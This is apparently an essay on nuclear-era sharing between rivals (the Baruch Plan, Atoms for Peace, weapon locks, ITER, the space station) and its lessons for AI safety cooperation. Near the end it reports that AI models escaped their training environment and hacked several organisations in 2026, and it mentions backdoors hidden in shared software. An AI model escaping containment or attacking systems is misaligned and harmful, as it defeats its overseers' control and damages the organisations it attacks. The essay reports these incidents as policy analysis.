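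The consultants first tried to design a system of inspection, but decided that inspection alone would not work. Much the same steps lead to reactor fuel and to a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge a government's intentions. A single plant for enriching uranium (raising the share of uranium-235, the isotope that readily splits) would need about 300 inspectors, checking people as well as meters. The consultants thought the work would be too dreary to attract good scientists, and that poor ones would miss things because nobody can look intelligently for a factory if they have never heard of the principle it works on.

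The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed international ownership. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would carry out every dangerous activity, and no country could legally do so on its own. If a government opened a uranium mine, the mine alone would be a violation, and nobody would need to prove what the ore was for.

An activity counted as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: finding the raw material, turning it into plutonium or enriched uranium, and making the weapon. So the Authority would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium deposits and run the mines and refineries. It would also own the enrichment plants, the reactors that made plutonium and the stockpiles. It alone would do research on atomic explosives, to avoid falling behind any country that cheated.

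Countries and companies could do the rest under licence, including using radioactive tracers in medicine, running small research reactors, and eventually building power stations with fuel leased from the Authority. The fuel would be "denatured", or mixed with other isotopes that made it useless for a bomb without further processing. The consultants thought a country that seized the fuel from a power reactor would need two or three years to make a few weapons from it. They were too hopeful about plutonium, because weapons designers can use the mixture of isotopes that ordinary power reactors produce, but denaturing works much better for uranium.

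The Authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles around the world. If one country seized those on its territory, the others would have warning and plants of their own to use in response. The plan tried to keep every major country about equally far from having a bomb, though it did not make atomic war impossible.

The consultants wanted the United States to give up its lead in stages, roughly as follows.

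| Stage | Knowledge the United States releases | What the Authority takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Talks at the United Nations | Enough theory for others to judge the plan | Nothing |
| Authority founded | Most of the remaining science | Surveys and control of uranium and thorium |
| Industrial production | Know-how for building and running plants | Enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, including the American ones |
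| Explosives | How to build a bomb | Weapons research, after which no country may own bombs |

Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped country up to a year on a five-year bomb programme. The consultants left the dates to negotiation, and neither group would say when the United States should stop making bombs. They assured American readers that if the scheme collapsed partway, the United States would still have its plants and remain ahead.

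### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the text of his speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June, keeps the Authority and most of its powers. Baruch's main addition was punishment, which he wanted to be "immediate, swift, and sure". According to Carnegie Endowment (2005), this went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had.

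The UN Charter let any of the five permanent members of the Security Council veto such a punishment. Baruch insisted that no country should be able to use its veto to shield a violator. He reasoned that once the Authority had built plants around the world, a country that seized one might have a bomb within twelve months, which would leave little time for debate.

Baruch was right about the urgency, but the clause would have added little safety. Punishing the Soviet Union for building a bomb would have meant war, and countries willing to fight that war could have done so without a vote in the Security Council. The Soviet government saw the clause as a way for an American-led majority to condemn the Soviet Union whenever it liked, so the clause seriously hurt Baruch's diplomacy.

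Baruch also said explicitly that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working and the punishments were in place.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, responded five days later with a nearly opposite proposal. *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from the time, describes a treaty requiring countries to outlaw atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six. Only the United States had any stocks. Governments would punish violators within their borders, according to *Soviet’s Proposal*, another press report. In July Gromyko added that the Security Council could impose sanctions on states, but he called the importance of inspection "greatly exaggerated", according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*.

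The Soviet position then moved a little. In October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the delegation, warned his superiors that they appeared to oppose any verification. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested offering permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, which would still have let Moscow veto a punishment. Stalin approved the suggestion on 9 November. David Holloway discusses this exchange, found in documents from Stalin's files, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (2020).

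On 30 December 1946 the Commission approved Baruch's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The recommendations then needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and they never received it. In June 1947, during talks that continued into 1948, the Soviets proposed letting countries own their atomic plants under periodic international inspection. Washington thought this far too weak, but it resembles the system most of the world accepted twenty years later.

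### Who gives up the advantage first

Each plan was safe for the country that wrote it, even if the plan broke down. If Baruch's had broken down after a year, foreign geologists would have surveyed Soviet uranium while the United States still had its bombs and factories. If Gromyko's had, the United States would already have destroyed its bombs, while the Soviet Union could have continued a secret programme with no inspectors to find it. Barnard and colleagues had required any scheme to leave a nation such as the United States relatively secure if it failed.

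Both governments had serious reasons for refusing to go first. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home and saw the bomb as its way to counter the Soviet army in Europe, according to OSTI's *international control*. Secrecy helped defend the Soviet Union, because inspectors searching the country for uranium would also have learned the locations of factories that American bombers could target.

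Smaller steps might have helped. The United States could, for example, have locked up some bombs each time inspectors gained access to another region. Stimson's proposal was better than Baruch's in this respect, because locking bombs up is easier to reverse than destroying them and so less risky to do first. But Stimson did not explain how Washington would know that Soviet work had stopped. Some concessions, such as revealing American bomb designs or a map of Soviet industry, also can't be made in small amounts or taken back.

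Many historians think the order of steps made no difference because Stalin would have rejected any terms. He had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Forty years later Gromyko said he was sure Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Even the concession on inspection seems tactical, since Skobeltsyn's complaint was that the Soviet position looked weak. Holloway concludes that careful Soviet diplomacy does not mean Stalin and Molotov thought agreement was possible, or even desirable.

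This view is probably right about the bomb itself. But Gromyko also said that Stalin knew Truman would not give up atomic weapons, so Stalin refused partly because of a reasonable guess about American intentions. In August 1946, while the talks were going on, Truman signed a law that stopped American officials from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. Two-thirds of the Senate would have had to approve a treaty giving the same secrets to an authority with Soviet members. Nobody tested Bohr's approach, because by 1946 Stalin had seen the bomb used and had good reason to think that his allies had hidden it from him.

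Washington and Moscow did reach agreements on nuclear weapons in the 1960s, when both had many of them and neither had to surrender a monopoly or abandon work on its first bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that writers on AI tend to treat the Baruch Plan's failure as a warning, though some want to revive the Acheson-Lilienthal idea. A later section covers such proposals.

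### Atoms for Peace and Article IV

By December 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain both had the bomb. That month President Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that governments donate some of their nuclear material to a new international agency, which would supply it for medicine, farming and electricity. His "Atoms for Peace" plan required nobody to disarm, so it avoided the quarrel over who should disarm first. Eisenhower also saw a competitive advantage in it. He wrote in his diary two days after the speech that the United States could give two or three times as much as the Soviets and still improve its relative position.

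When Molotov met the American Secretary of State in 1954, he objected, correctly, that power reactors would also produce material for bombs. The Soviet Union joined the negotiations anyway, partly because it did not want the United States to dominate peaceful nuclear trade. It then backed India and other developing countries that resisted strict inspections. The IAEA opened in 1957, but it never became the large store of donated nuclear material that Eisenhower had described, because suppliers preferred to deal directly with their customers.

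The United States and the Soviet Union shared a lot of civilian nuclear technology with other countries. The United States signed agreements with dozens of countries, trained their scientists and helped pay for research reactors. The Soviet Union did the same for its allies and for countries it wanted to win over. At a UN conference in Geneva in 1955, scientists published previously secret methods for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel.

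The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, made this trade part of a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them and accept IAEA inspection. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. The nuclear powers also promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but many other members think they have not.

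Article IV does not oblige a supplier to hand over any particular machine. It also doesn't mention enrichment or plutonium extraction, which the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants wanted no national government to control. Iran has argued that the article's right to peaceful nuclear energy covers enrichment, while American governments have often denied it. On Iran's reading, a country can build nearly everything it needs for a bomb while under inspection and then leave the treaty on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

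The treaty thus relies on national ownership checked by inspectors, the combination the consultants had called hopeless. It has worked better than they expected. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. Inspection is only part of the reason, since many countries that could have built a bomb relied on American protection instead. Inspectors also missed a large secret programme in Iraq until after the 1991 Gulf War, though some of it was close to buildings they visited regularly.

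### India's reactor, and whether it was typical

India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear explosion in CIRUS, a reactor that Canada had supplied on the promise that India would use it only for peaceful purposes. The 1956 agreement did not provide for Canadian inspectors to check this. In 1971 the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned India that Canada would regard any nuclear explosion as a breach. India set one off anyway and called it peaceful. That claim was more plausible then than it is now, because the United States was also exploring nuclear explosives for digging harbours and releasing natural gas. But an explosive that can move earth can also destroy a city, so the promise did not keep India from gaining the ability to make a bomb.

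One case can't show whether civilian nuclear aid usually helps weapons to spread. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann tried to measure this in *Spreading Temptation* (2009). He compared more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements, signed between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000, with when countries started weapons programmes or acquired a bomb. He used statistical models to control for other likely causes, such as wealth, military disputes and alliances with a nuclear power.

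In a simple comparison, a country with at least one civilian nuclear agreement was about 500% more likely to start a weapons programme in a given year than a country with none. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France started their programmes without civilian aid, before any was on offer. Every country that started one from 1955 to 2000 had received some. Fuhrmann found that aid mattered most for countries facing military threats. He argued that even aid that looks harmless provides trained staff and working reactors, which make a bomb cheaper and give leaders more confidence that they can build one.

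The 500% figure can be misleading. Countries very rarely start weapons programmes, so the chance is tiny even when it is six times as high, and most recipients never tried to start one. By the 1960s, so many countries had signed an agreement that almost any new programme would have come after one. The figure also counts a signed agreement as aid, whether or not anyone delivered a reactor.

Several critics replied in the journal *International Security* in 2010. One difficulty is that leaders who already want a bomb have good reason to seek civilian help, so the ambition can lead to the aid. Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, puts more weight on what he calls sensitive assistance, meaning bomb designs, weapons-grade material, and plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, found that IAEA projects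 related to making and processing nuclear fuel were associated with weapons programmes, while help with subjects such as medicine was not.

Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or get weapons. He suggests this is because such programmes attract foreign attention and give a country more to lose from sanctions. His result and Fuhrmann's can both be right, because Fuhrmann counted agreements rather than power programmes, and many of those agreements covered only training or research. A country with a research reactor and a few hundred trained physicists has gained useful skills without depending on foreign fuel for its electricity.

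There is fairly good evidence that civilian aid made bombs easier to build for governments that wanted them, as India's reactor did. The evidence on whether aid made governments want bombs is weaker. Suppliers can act on the first finding by looking closely at what they provide, because a plant for extracting plutonium carries far more risk than radiotherapy machines, which carry little.

### A fuel bank in Kazakhstan

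The low-enriched uranium bank in Kazakhstan applies that distinction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and bomb designers generally want about 90%. The same centrifuges can produce all of these, so a country that enriches its own fuel also has the means to make bomb material. The IAEA therefore set up a reserve of low-enriched uranium to give countries one less reason to build centrifuges.

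The bank cost about $150 million. The investor Warren Buffett gave $50 million through the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the rest came mainly from the United States, the European Union and a few other governments. Since 2019 the bank has held 90 tonnes of uranium at a plant in the city of Oskemen, enough to run one large reactor for about three years. A country can buy from it at the market price if its normal supply fails for exceptional reasons and it cannot find another seller. The country must have all its nuclear activities under IAEA inspection and may not enrich the uranium further without permission, but it does not have to give up its right to enrich.

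India could not have used such a bank when the Americans stopped fuelling Tarapur, because it refused inspection of all its plants. A country that does qualify has better protection than a single supplier's promise, since the IAEA applies published conditions and has no trade disputes of its own. But the IAEA still decides whether to supply the fuel, which is one reason the bank has not persuaded governments that want independence, such as Iran's, to stop enriching uranium. No country drew on the bank in its first five years with uranium in store. This may mean that the ordinary market works well, but it makes the bank's effect on countries' plans hard to measure.

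The fuel also carries some risk. Enriching natural uranium to reactor fuel takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so a country with hidden centrifuges could make a bomb much faster by starting with the bank's uranium. Withholding centrifuges is a useful precaution, but inspectors still have to track the fuel.

### Skills that nobody wrote down

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers and studied how the bomb had spread. They concluded that bomb-making depends heavily on tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by doing and can't fully put into words. Equations and computer programs only approximate what happens in a nuclear explosion, so designers have to judge when to trust them. New designers learned this judgment over years of working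 beside experienced ones. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested that if everyone stopped designing bombs for a generation, the world would partly "uninvent" them, and a later team would have to rediscover much of the craft.

The Soviets had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb and still took about as long to copy it as the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain decided to build its own bomb in 1947 and tested one in 1952, although British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. A shortage of uranium also slowed the Soviets, so their case is weaker evidence of the need for expertise than it seems. But a lack of expertise did limit what Moscow could do with its spies' reports. According to a Wilson Center paper on Soviet espionage, at first only Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head, was competent to evaluate them.

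An American experiment suggests that bomb designs are easier to work out than MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument might imply. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. But they didn't have to make the plutonium, shape it or fit the parts together, and unwritten skill probably matters most at those stages.

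Barnard and colleagues had relied on a similar distinction in 1946, when they argued that early disclosures of theory would not give other countries American "experience and know-how". Their schedule was sensible on this point. Documents alone transfer less than a government giving them to a rival may fear, or than a poor country receiving them may hope. Training transfers far more, and it was a large part of what Atoms for Peace provided. A physicist who runs a hospital's isotope laboratory can later join a weapons programme.

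Model weights do not fit this pattern well. Training a frontier model takes a lot of unwritten skill, but running one from its weights takes much less. A government that obtained the weights and had suitable chips would therefore have far less left to do than Libya did with its bomb design.

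## Limited sharing that rivals have managed: safety devices, space and research facilities

During the Cold War, the United States tried to keep its bomb designs from the Soviet Union, but it wanted the Soviets to know how to lock their bombs against unauthorized use. Rivals have also run a space station together, and seven powers are jointly building a fusion reactor. These efforts may have gone ahead because they were far more modest than the 1946 plans for international control of atomic energy.

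### Locks for an enemy's bombs

In late 1960 Harold Agnew, a physicist at Los Alamos, toured NATO air bases in Europe with members of Congress. He saw allied warplanes carrying American atomic bombs, with a single young American soldier guarding them. Engineers at the Sandia laboratory in New Mexico developed the permissive action link, a coded lock for such weapons. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the armed forces to install it on American nuclear weapons in Europe.

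A permissive action link is a switch in a nuclear weapon's arming circuit. Unless someone enters the right code, the switch stays open and the weapon cannot arm. The first versions used short number codes. Later ones take longer codes and disable the weapon after several wrong guesses, and designers bury them inside the warhead so that a thief cannot simply bypass them.

American officials had a selfish reason to want these locks on Soviet weapons too, because a Soviet officer who launched a missile without orders could have killed millions of Americans. A lock makes an unauthorized launch less likely without making the missile faster or more accurate, so even a government worried about relative gains loses little by sharing it. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's top lawyer, described the locks in a public speech in Michigan. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In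 Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, note that the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive weapons information.

Later requests were harder to meet. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) compares four cases in which American officials considered sharing nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union in the 1960s, China and Russia in the 1990s, and Pakistan after 2001. The United States had an interest in preventing accidents and theft in all four cases, but it helped some countries more than others. Ding argues that the complexity of the technology explains the difference. Americans could describe an early lock in general terms, but modern safety systems are part of the warhead's design, so teaching someone to build them requires passing on unwritten skills without revealing how the warhead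 works. Scientists can do that only if they have worked together long enough to trust each other.

Russian and American weapons scientists built that kind of relationship after the directors of their laboratories exchanged visits in early 1992. American aid to Russia soon included armoured blankets for warheads in transit and safer railway cars. China asked about permissive action links in the same decade, but the Clinton administration refused to help because it feared revealing too much about American warheads. Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that China and the United States began working together on civilian nuclear science soon after their political opening in the early 1970s. But contacts between their weapons laboratories began only in the 1990s and ended within a few years, amid accusations of Chinese spying.

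The United States gave Pakistan about $100 million in help to guard its nuclear weapons, including helicopters and night-vision goggles, but did not share the locks that prevent unauthorized use, The New York Times reported in 2007. Pakistani officials also worried that an American lock might contain a hidden off switch.

Ding's explanation is plausible, but four cases are too few to separate the effects of complexity from those of politics. Russia in the 1990s was poor and fairly friendly, and Washington was very worried that someone would steal Russian warheads. China was less poor and less friendly, so it needed the help less and could not get it as easily. Scientists also need their governments' permission to meet, so good working relationships between them depend partly on good political relations.

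A drawback of locks is that they can make a quick launch easier. A government that worries about theft may store its warheads and missiles separately, but once it trusts its locks, it can hand assembled weapons to units in the field. That would be a serious objection to giving locks to a country like Pakistan, which reportedly kept its weapons disassembled in peacetime.

### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

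President Reagan offered to share missile defence technology with the Soviets, a much bigger offer than a lock. In 1983 he had started the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on shooting down nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders feared that such a shield would help the United States strike first. A shield that could stop 500 warheads would be almost useless against an attack with 5,000, but if an American first strike left the Soviet Union with only 400, it could stop all of them.

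Reagan proposed to remove the danger by sharing the missile shield with the Soviet Union. He made the offer at Geneva in 1985, but the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, did not find it credible, according to the Nuclear Museum. Reagan repeated it at Reykjavik on 11 October 1986, proposing a treaty that would commit the United States to share the benefits as both sides eliminated their ballistic missiles. According to the American record of that afternoon, *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously, because the United States would not let the Soviets have oil-drilling equipment or even milk factories, and that giving them its high technology would be "a second American Revolution".

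Reagan replied that he would give up the project himself if he thought others would not get the benefits. Gorbachev said he did not think the president knew what the project contained.

The next morning Reagan argued that sharing was in America's own interest, since a defence that everyone had would threaten nobody, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986). Gorbachev wanted both countries to promise to stay for ten years in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, and to keep SDI research inside laboratories during that time. The *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986) records that Reagan accepted the ten years but wanted to continue all the "research, development, and testing" that the treaty allowed. They could not agree on whether to restrict research to laboratories and went home without a deal.

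Reagan probably meant his offer to share the missile shield, but Gorbachev was still right to doubt it. Nobody had a working shield to share. Reagan would leave office in January 1989, and a later president could have decided that the Soviets had broken some condition. Sharing the shield would also have shown Soviet engineers how to get past it, so the Pentagon would have had good reason to resist.

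Reagan also reminded Gorbachev of the American offer of 1946, which is unlikely to have helped much because the Soviets had considered it a trap. Gorbachev's remark about milk factories suggests a better approach. A government that wants a rival to believe it will share advanced technology in twenty years could begin by selling it ordinary technology now. The locks didn't require the Soviets to trust a promise about the future, because the Americans could explain them immediately.

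### ITER

The two leaders got further on fusion, which releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. Gorbachev had suggested a joint project at Geneva, and at Reykjavik Reagan praised their officials' "breakthrough on nuclear fusion". That project became ITER, an experimental reactor under construction in southern France. It uses magnets to hold a very hot gas in place, a method of little use for making bombs. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had already declassified most of their research on this method by 1958.

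ITER has seven members: China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Europe contributes almost half the cost and the others split the rest equally, according to Leave Russia, a site that tracks organisations' ties with Russia. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the members contribute mostly components and buildings rather than money. Each member can use all the project's results in its own research programme, even if it bears only about 9% of the cost.

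Each member also wanted its own companies to learn how to build a reactor. ITER therefore divided the work among them, even where this raised costs. Korean and European manufacturers, for example, each built some of the nine sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the hot gas. Some sections arrived with edges too uneven to weld together as planned.

ITER had planned to run a brief, low-energy test in 2025. It now plans to start research in 2034 and to use its full fuel mixture, deuterium and tritium, in 2039, four years later than in the previous plan. Becoulet, a senior ITER scientist, blames the delays on late deliveries, quality problems, trouble with the regulator, Covid and unrealistic plans. IPPLM, a Polish fusion institute, puts the extra cost at €5 billion. According to Nuclear Engineering International, part of the increase comes from replacing the planned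 beryllium lining with tungsten, which should last longer.

Large nuclear projects in single countries also run late, so not all of these problems come from having seven members. But a company that delivers a bad part to a normal project risks losing the contract, whereas ITER could not easily take the work away from a member government.

Russia stayed in the ITER nuclear fusion project after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The European Union shut Russian state institutions out of several of its scientific programmes, but ITER's rules do not let members expel one another, as Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions* explains. Russia shipped a 9-metre magnet to France later in 2022. In May 2025 three members of the European Parliament asked how the European Commission planned to end Russia's participation. Russian representatives still attended the ITER Council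 meeting in June 2026, according to ITER (2026).

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, was much freer than ITER to end its cooperation with Russia. Russia had a cooperation agreement with CERN but was never a full member, and CERN let the agreement expire in November 2024. CERN's physics has no more military value than ITER's, so the two probably acted differently because their rules differed and ITER still needed parts from Russia.

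### The space station and the Wolf Amendment

Russia joined the International Space Station in 1993, when the project was over budget and the Russian space programme was nearly bankrupt. The United States hoped to save money and to give Russian rocket engineers work that did not involve selling missiles abroad. It paid Russia $400 million for joint flights and other preparatory work, and also paid for the station's first module, which a Russian company built.

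Five space agencies representing 15 countries built the International Space Station, but the United States pays most of the running costs. NASA's share is nearly $3 billion a year, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The smaller partners contribute equipment in return for research time. Canada, for example, supplied the robotic arm and gets about 2% of the research time outside the Russian section.

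Under the 1998 International Space Station agreement, each partner owns the modules it provides, and for patent purposes an invention made in a module generally counts as made in the country that registered the module. Russian and American engineers must exchange the information needed to connect their modules and operate them safely, but they can usually keep detailed designs and manufacturing methods to themselves.

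The two main sections of the International Space Station depend on each other. The Russian section has the main engines that keep the station from falling out of orbit. The American section supplies much of the electricity and has the gyroscopes that usually keep the station pointing the right way. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2023), NASA said the station "was designed to be interdependent" and that no partner could currently run it without the other.

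This arrangement held after the invasion of Ukraine. Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, threatened to stop working with the other partners over Western sanctions. He lost his job in July 2022, and in April 2023 Russia committed to stay until at least 2028. In July 2026 the heads of the two agencies agreed to continue until 2030, according to *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* (2026).

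The agencies also fly each other's crew members. DW's *Russia, US extend joint ISS flights to 2025* explains that this keeps at least one Russian and one American aboard to look after their own sections if one country's spacecraft stops flying. The agencies extended the arrangement again in November 2026, according to Lenta.ru's *НАСА и «Роскосмос» продлили соглашение о перекрестных полетах на МКС* (2026).

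The dependence has not always been mutual. From 2011, when NASA retired the space shuttle, until SpaceX began carrying crews in 2020, American astronauts could reach the station only on Russian rockets. By the end Russia was charging about $90 million a seat. Cooperation on the station did not stop Russia from annexing Crimea in 2014 or launching a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The partners kept the project going by separating it from nearly all their other dealings.

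Cooperation on the International Space Station will also end when the station is retired. NASA plans to bring the ageing station down around 2030, although GAO's *Low-Earth Orbit* (2026) found that NASA had not documented how it would decide between doing so and extending the station's operation again. NASA wants American companies to build the replacements, while Russia plans a station of its own.

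China has never joined the International Space Station. Since 2011 a clause in NASA's annual budget, the Wolf Amendment, has banned the agency from spending money on bilateral cooperation with the Chinese government or Chinese companies. The ban does not apply if Congress authorises an activity, or if NASA certifies, after consulting the FBI, that the activity would not pass on sensitive technology or involve officials responsible for human rights abuses. Multilateral meetings are usually allowed, but the limits of the ban have not always been clear. In 2013 NASA staff barred Chinese astronomers from a conference on planets around other stars, then let them apply again after American scientists threatened a boycott.

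Frank Wolf, the congressman behind the clause, worried about spying and about helping the Chinese army, which runs much of China's space programme. The worry had some basis. After a Chinese rocket carrying an American satellite crashed in 1996, the satellite's maker, Loral, helped investigate. American officials said its advice could also make Chinese missiles more reliable, and in 2002 Loral agreed to pay $14 million to settle the case.

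China finished its own three-module space station in 2022 despite the Wolf Amendment. Chinese leaders had approved a plan for a station in 1992, although supporters of cooperation sometimes say that exclusion pushed China to build it. It's hard to know whether American help would have sped the work up. The United States clearly lost the kind of mutual dependence it has with Russia, so if relations with China get worse, neither space agency will have a crew in orbit that needs the other.

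### Four conditions and where they fail

Each of these arrangements covered a single device or facility, so governments did not have to settle their wider quarrels first. But narrow scope was not enough to protect the nuclear security training centre that China and the United States opened outside Beijing in 2016. Its work, keeping nuclear material away from thieves, clearly serves both countries, but neither relied on the centre for anything essential. Competition between the two governments has derailed official cooperation, and only meetings between experts continue (NTI, 2026).

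Low military value also helps, and Reagan's shield was very hard to share because its military value was high. But military value does not fully explain what rivals share. A permissive action link is a lock built into a nuclear weapon, while the conference on distant planets had no military value. Powell's test is better because it asks whether the recipient could use what it gains to attack the supplier. By that test, the lock was safe to share, but Loral's advice on a civilian rocket was not.

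Equal contributions matter less than they seem to. The United States pays far more than Russia for the space station, and Europe pays about five times as much as any other member of ITER. The best example of equality is the Apollo-Soyuz mission of 1975, when an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit using a mechanism that let either craft play the active part. Relations then got worse, and the two countries' spacecraft did not dock again for twenty years. An American spacecraft could fly without a Soviet one, so neither side lost much by stopping.

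The remaining feature that the space station and ITER share is that partners would find it hard to leave. That difficulty wasn't enough to keep the ExoMars partnership together. A Russian rocket and landing platform were supposed to take a European rover to Mars, with launch planned for September 2022. The European Space Agency ended the partnership after the invasion of Ukraine, although this meant storing a finished rover and delaying the launch until at least 2028. Europe could wait to launch the rover, but the space station had people on board and about 400 tonnes of equipment that somebody had to keep in orbit.

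An arrangement that is hard to leave can also trap a partner. Rogozin's threats worried NASA because it depended on Russia, and ITER's members may keep paying for a late project partly because they have already spent so much. Arrangements seem strongest when each side needs something from the other every month and can see it arriving. Few kinds of sharing between rivals meet those conditions. When they don't, giving a rival something harmless immediately makes more sense than relying on a promise.

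### AI safety research between rivals

AI safety research seems well suited to this kind of sharing. If a Chinese model attacked foreign computers without orders, Americans would wish it had better safeguards, just as they wanted locks on Soviet missiles. But AI safety methods are often harder than those locks to separate from the technology they make safe. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer, is a safety technique that also made chatbots much more useful.

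Bucknall and colleagues ask which areas of research rivals could share despite this problem. They rate four areas on each of four risks: joint work could speed up dangerous AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal national secrets, or give a rival the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

| Area of research | Speeds up AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Reveals secrets | Allows sabotage or misuse |
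|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are written procedures and definitions, such as what counts as an AI incident or when a developer should stop and add safeguards. They score best because they mostly record what everyone already knows. The main danger is that governments and companies will push for international standards that favour their own products, as they often do.

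Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much compute went into training it. It is narrower than an open-ended search for information. An inspector might confirm that a developer used a particular set of data without learning anything else about the model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with cameras of an agreed resolution.

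The best precedent for joint work on verification comes from nuclear testing. At Reykjavik, Reagan asked for better ways to check compliance with a treaty limiting the size of underground explosions. The Americans favoured a method called CORRTEX, which measures how fast the shock wave from an explosion crushes a cable buried nearby. In 1988 American scientists used it at a Soviet test site, and Soviet scientists took their own instruments to Nevada. Both governments could then trust measurements that their own people had made, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

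Doing the same for AI would be harder. An inspector who visits a data centre to count chips may also learn about its security, and a rival that helps design the checking system could build in a secret way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the system in public and paying people who find flaws. They acknowledge that methods for checking how chips are used are at an early stage.

Evaluations test what a model can do. They are riskier to share because a good test has to bring out the model's full ability. Researchers found, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. A detailed test for help with biological weapons may contain sensitive biology and would also give anyone trying to build a dangerous model a way to measure their progress. Tests for false or biased answers are much less risky to share.

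The infrastructure rating covers both software tools and shared computers, whose risks differ widely. A joint computing cluster could run large safety experiments, but the same chips could train a model for cyberattacks. A simple program for running tests is much safer to share.

Bucknall and colleagues based their ratings on judgment rather than measurement, and rated only the risks. Protocols may be safe mainly because they transfer so little. Verification looks more valuable because the restraint that game theorists recommend depends on each side being able to tell whether the other is cheating. A government choosing between the two would be wise to accept the slightly higher risk of verification, since it could support a real agreement.

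Some cooperation already happens without governments arranging it. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing introduced residual networks, a way of training much deeper neural networks, and developers around the world soon adopted the method. This is a good argument for open research, but it also shows that nobody can be sure in advance which papers will advance the frontier.

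Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, makes a more practical proposal for the British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and have since changed their names. Under this proposal, the institutes would share information with their partners abroad if it contains no company secrets and could neither improve AI capabilities nor threaten national security if it leaked. They would generally withhold information that fails either test, and decide unclear cases one at a time.

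The institutes can readily share standards for testing and managing risk, definitions of incidents, software for running tests and lessons about setting up an institute. They need to think more carefully before sharing unfinished safety research, forecasts, detailed testing methods and test results for models already on sale. They should withhold pre-release test results, early access to models, model weights and reports of cyberattacks on AI companies, although they might share some of these with a close ally.

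Thurnherr wrote this for an international network of institutes that did not include China. If model access and early test results are too sensitive to share with Japan or Kenya, they are certainly too sensitive to share with China. Her list broadly agrees with the ratings in the table, but this is weaker support than it seems because she also co-wrote the paper by Bucknall and colleagues.

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic later found that its models had compromised three other organisations that month. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists these incidents along with others involving Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Full reports on the incidents could help attackers, so there is a good case for keeping the technical details private. But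 if one of the victims had been a Chinese hospital, officials in Beijing would have needed to know within hours that nobody in Washington had ordered the attack.

### The American-Chinese talks of 2026

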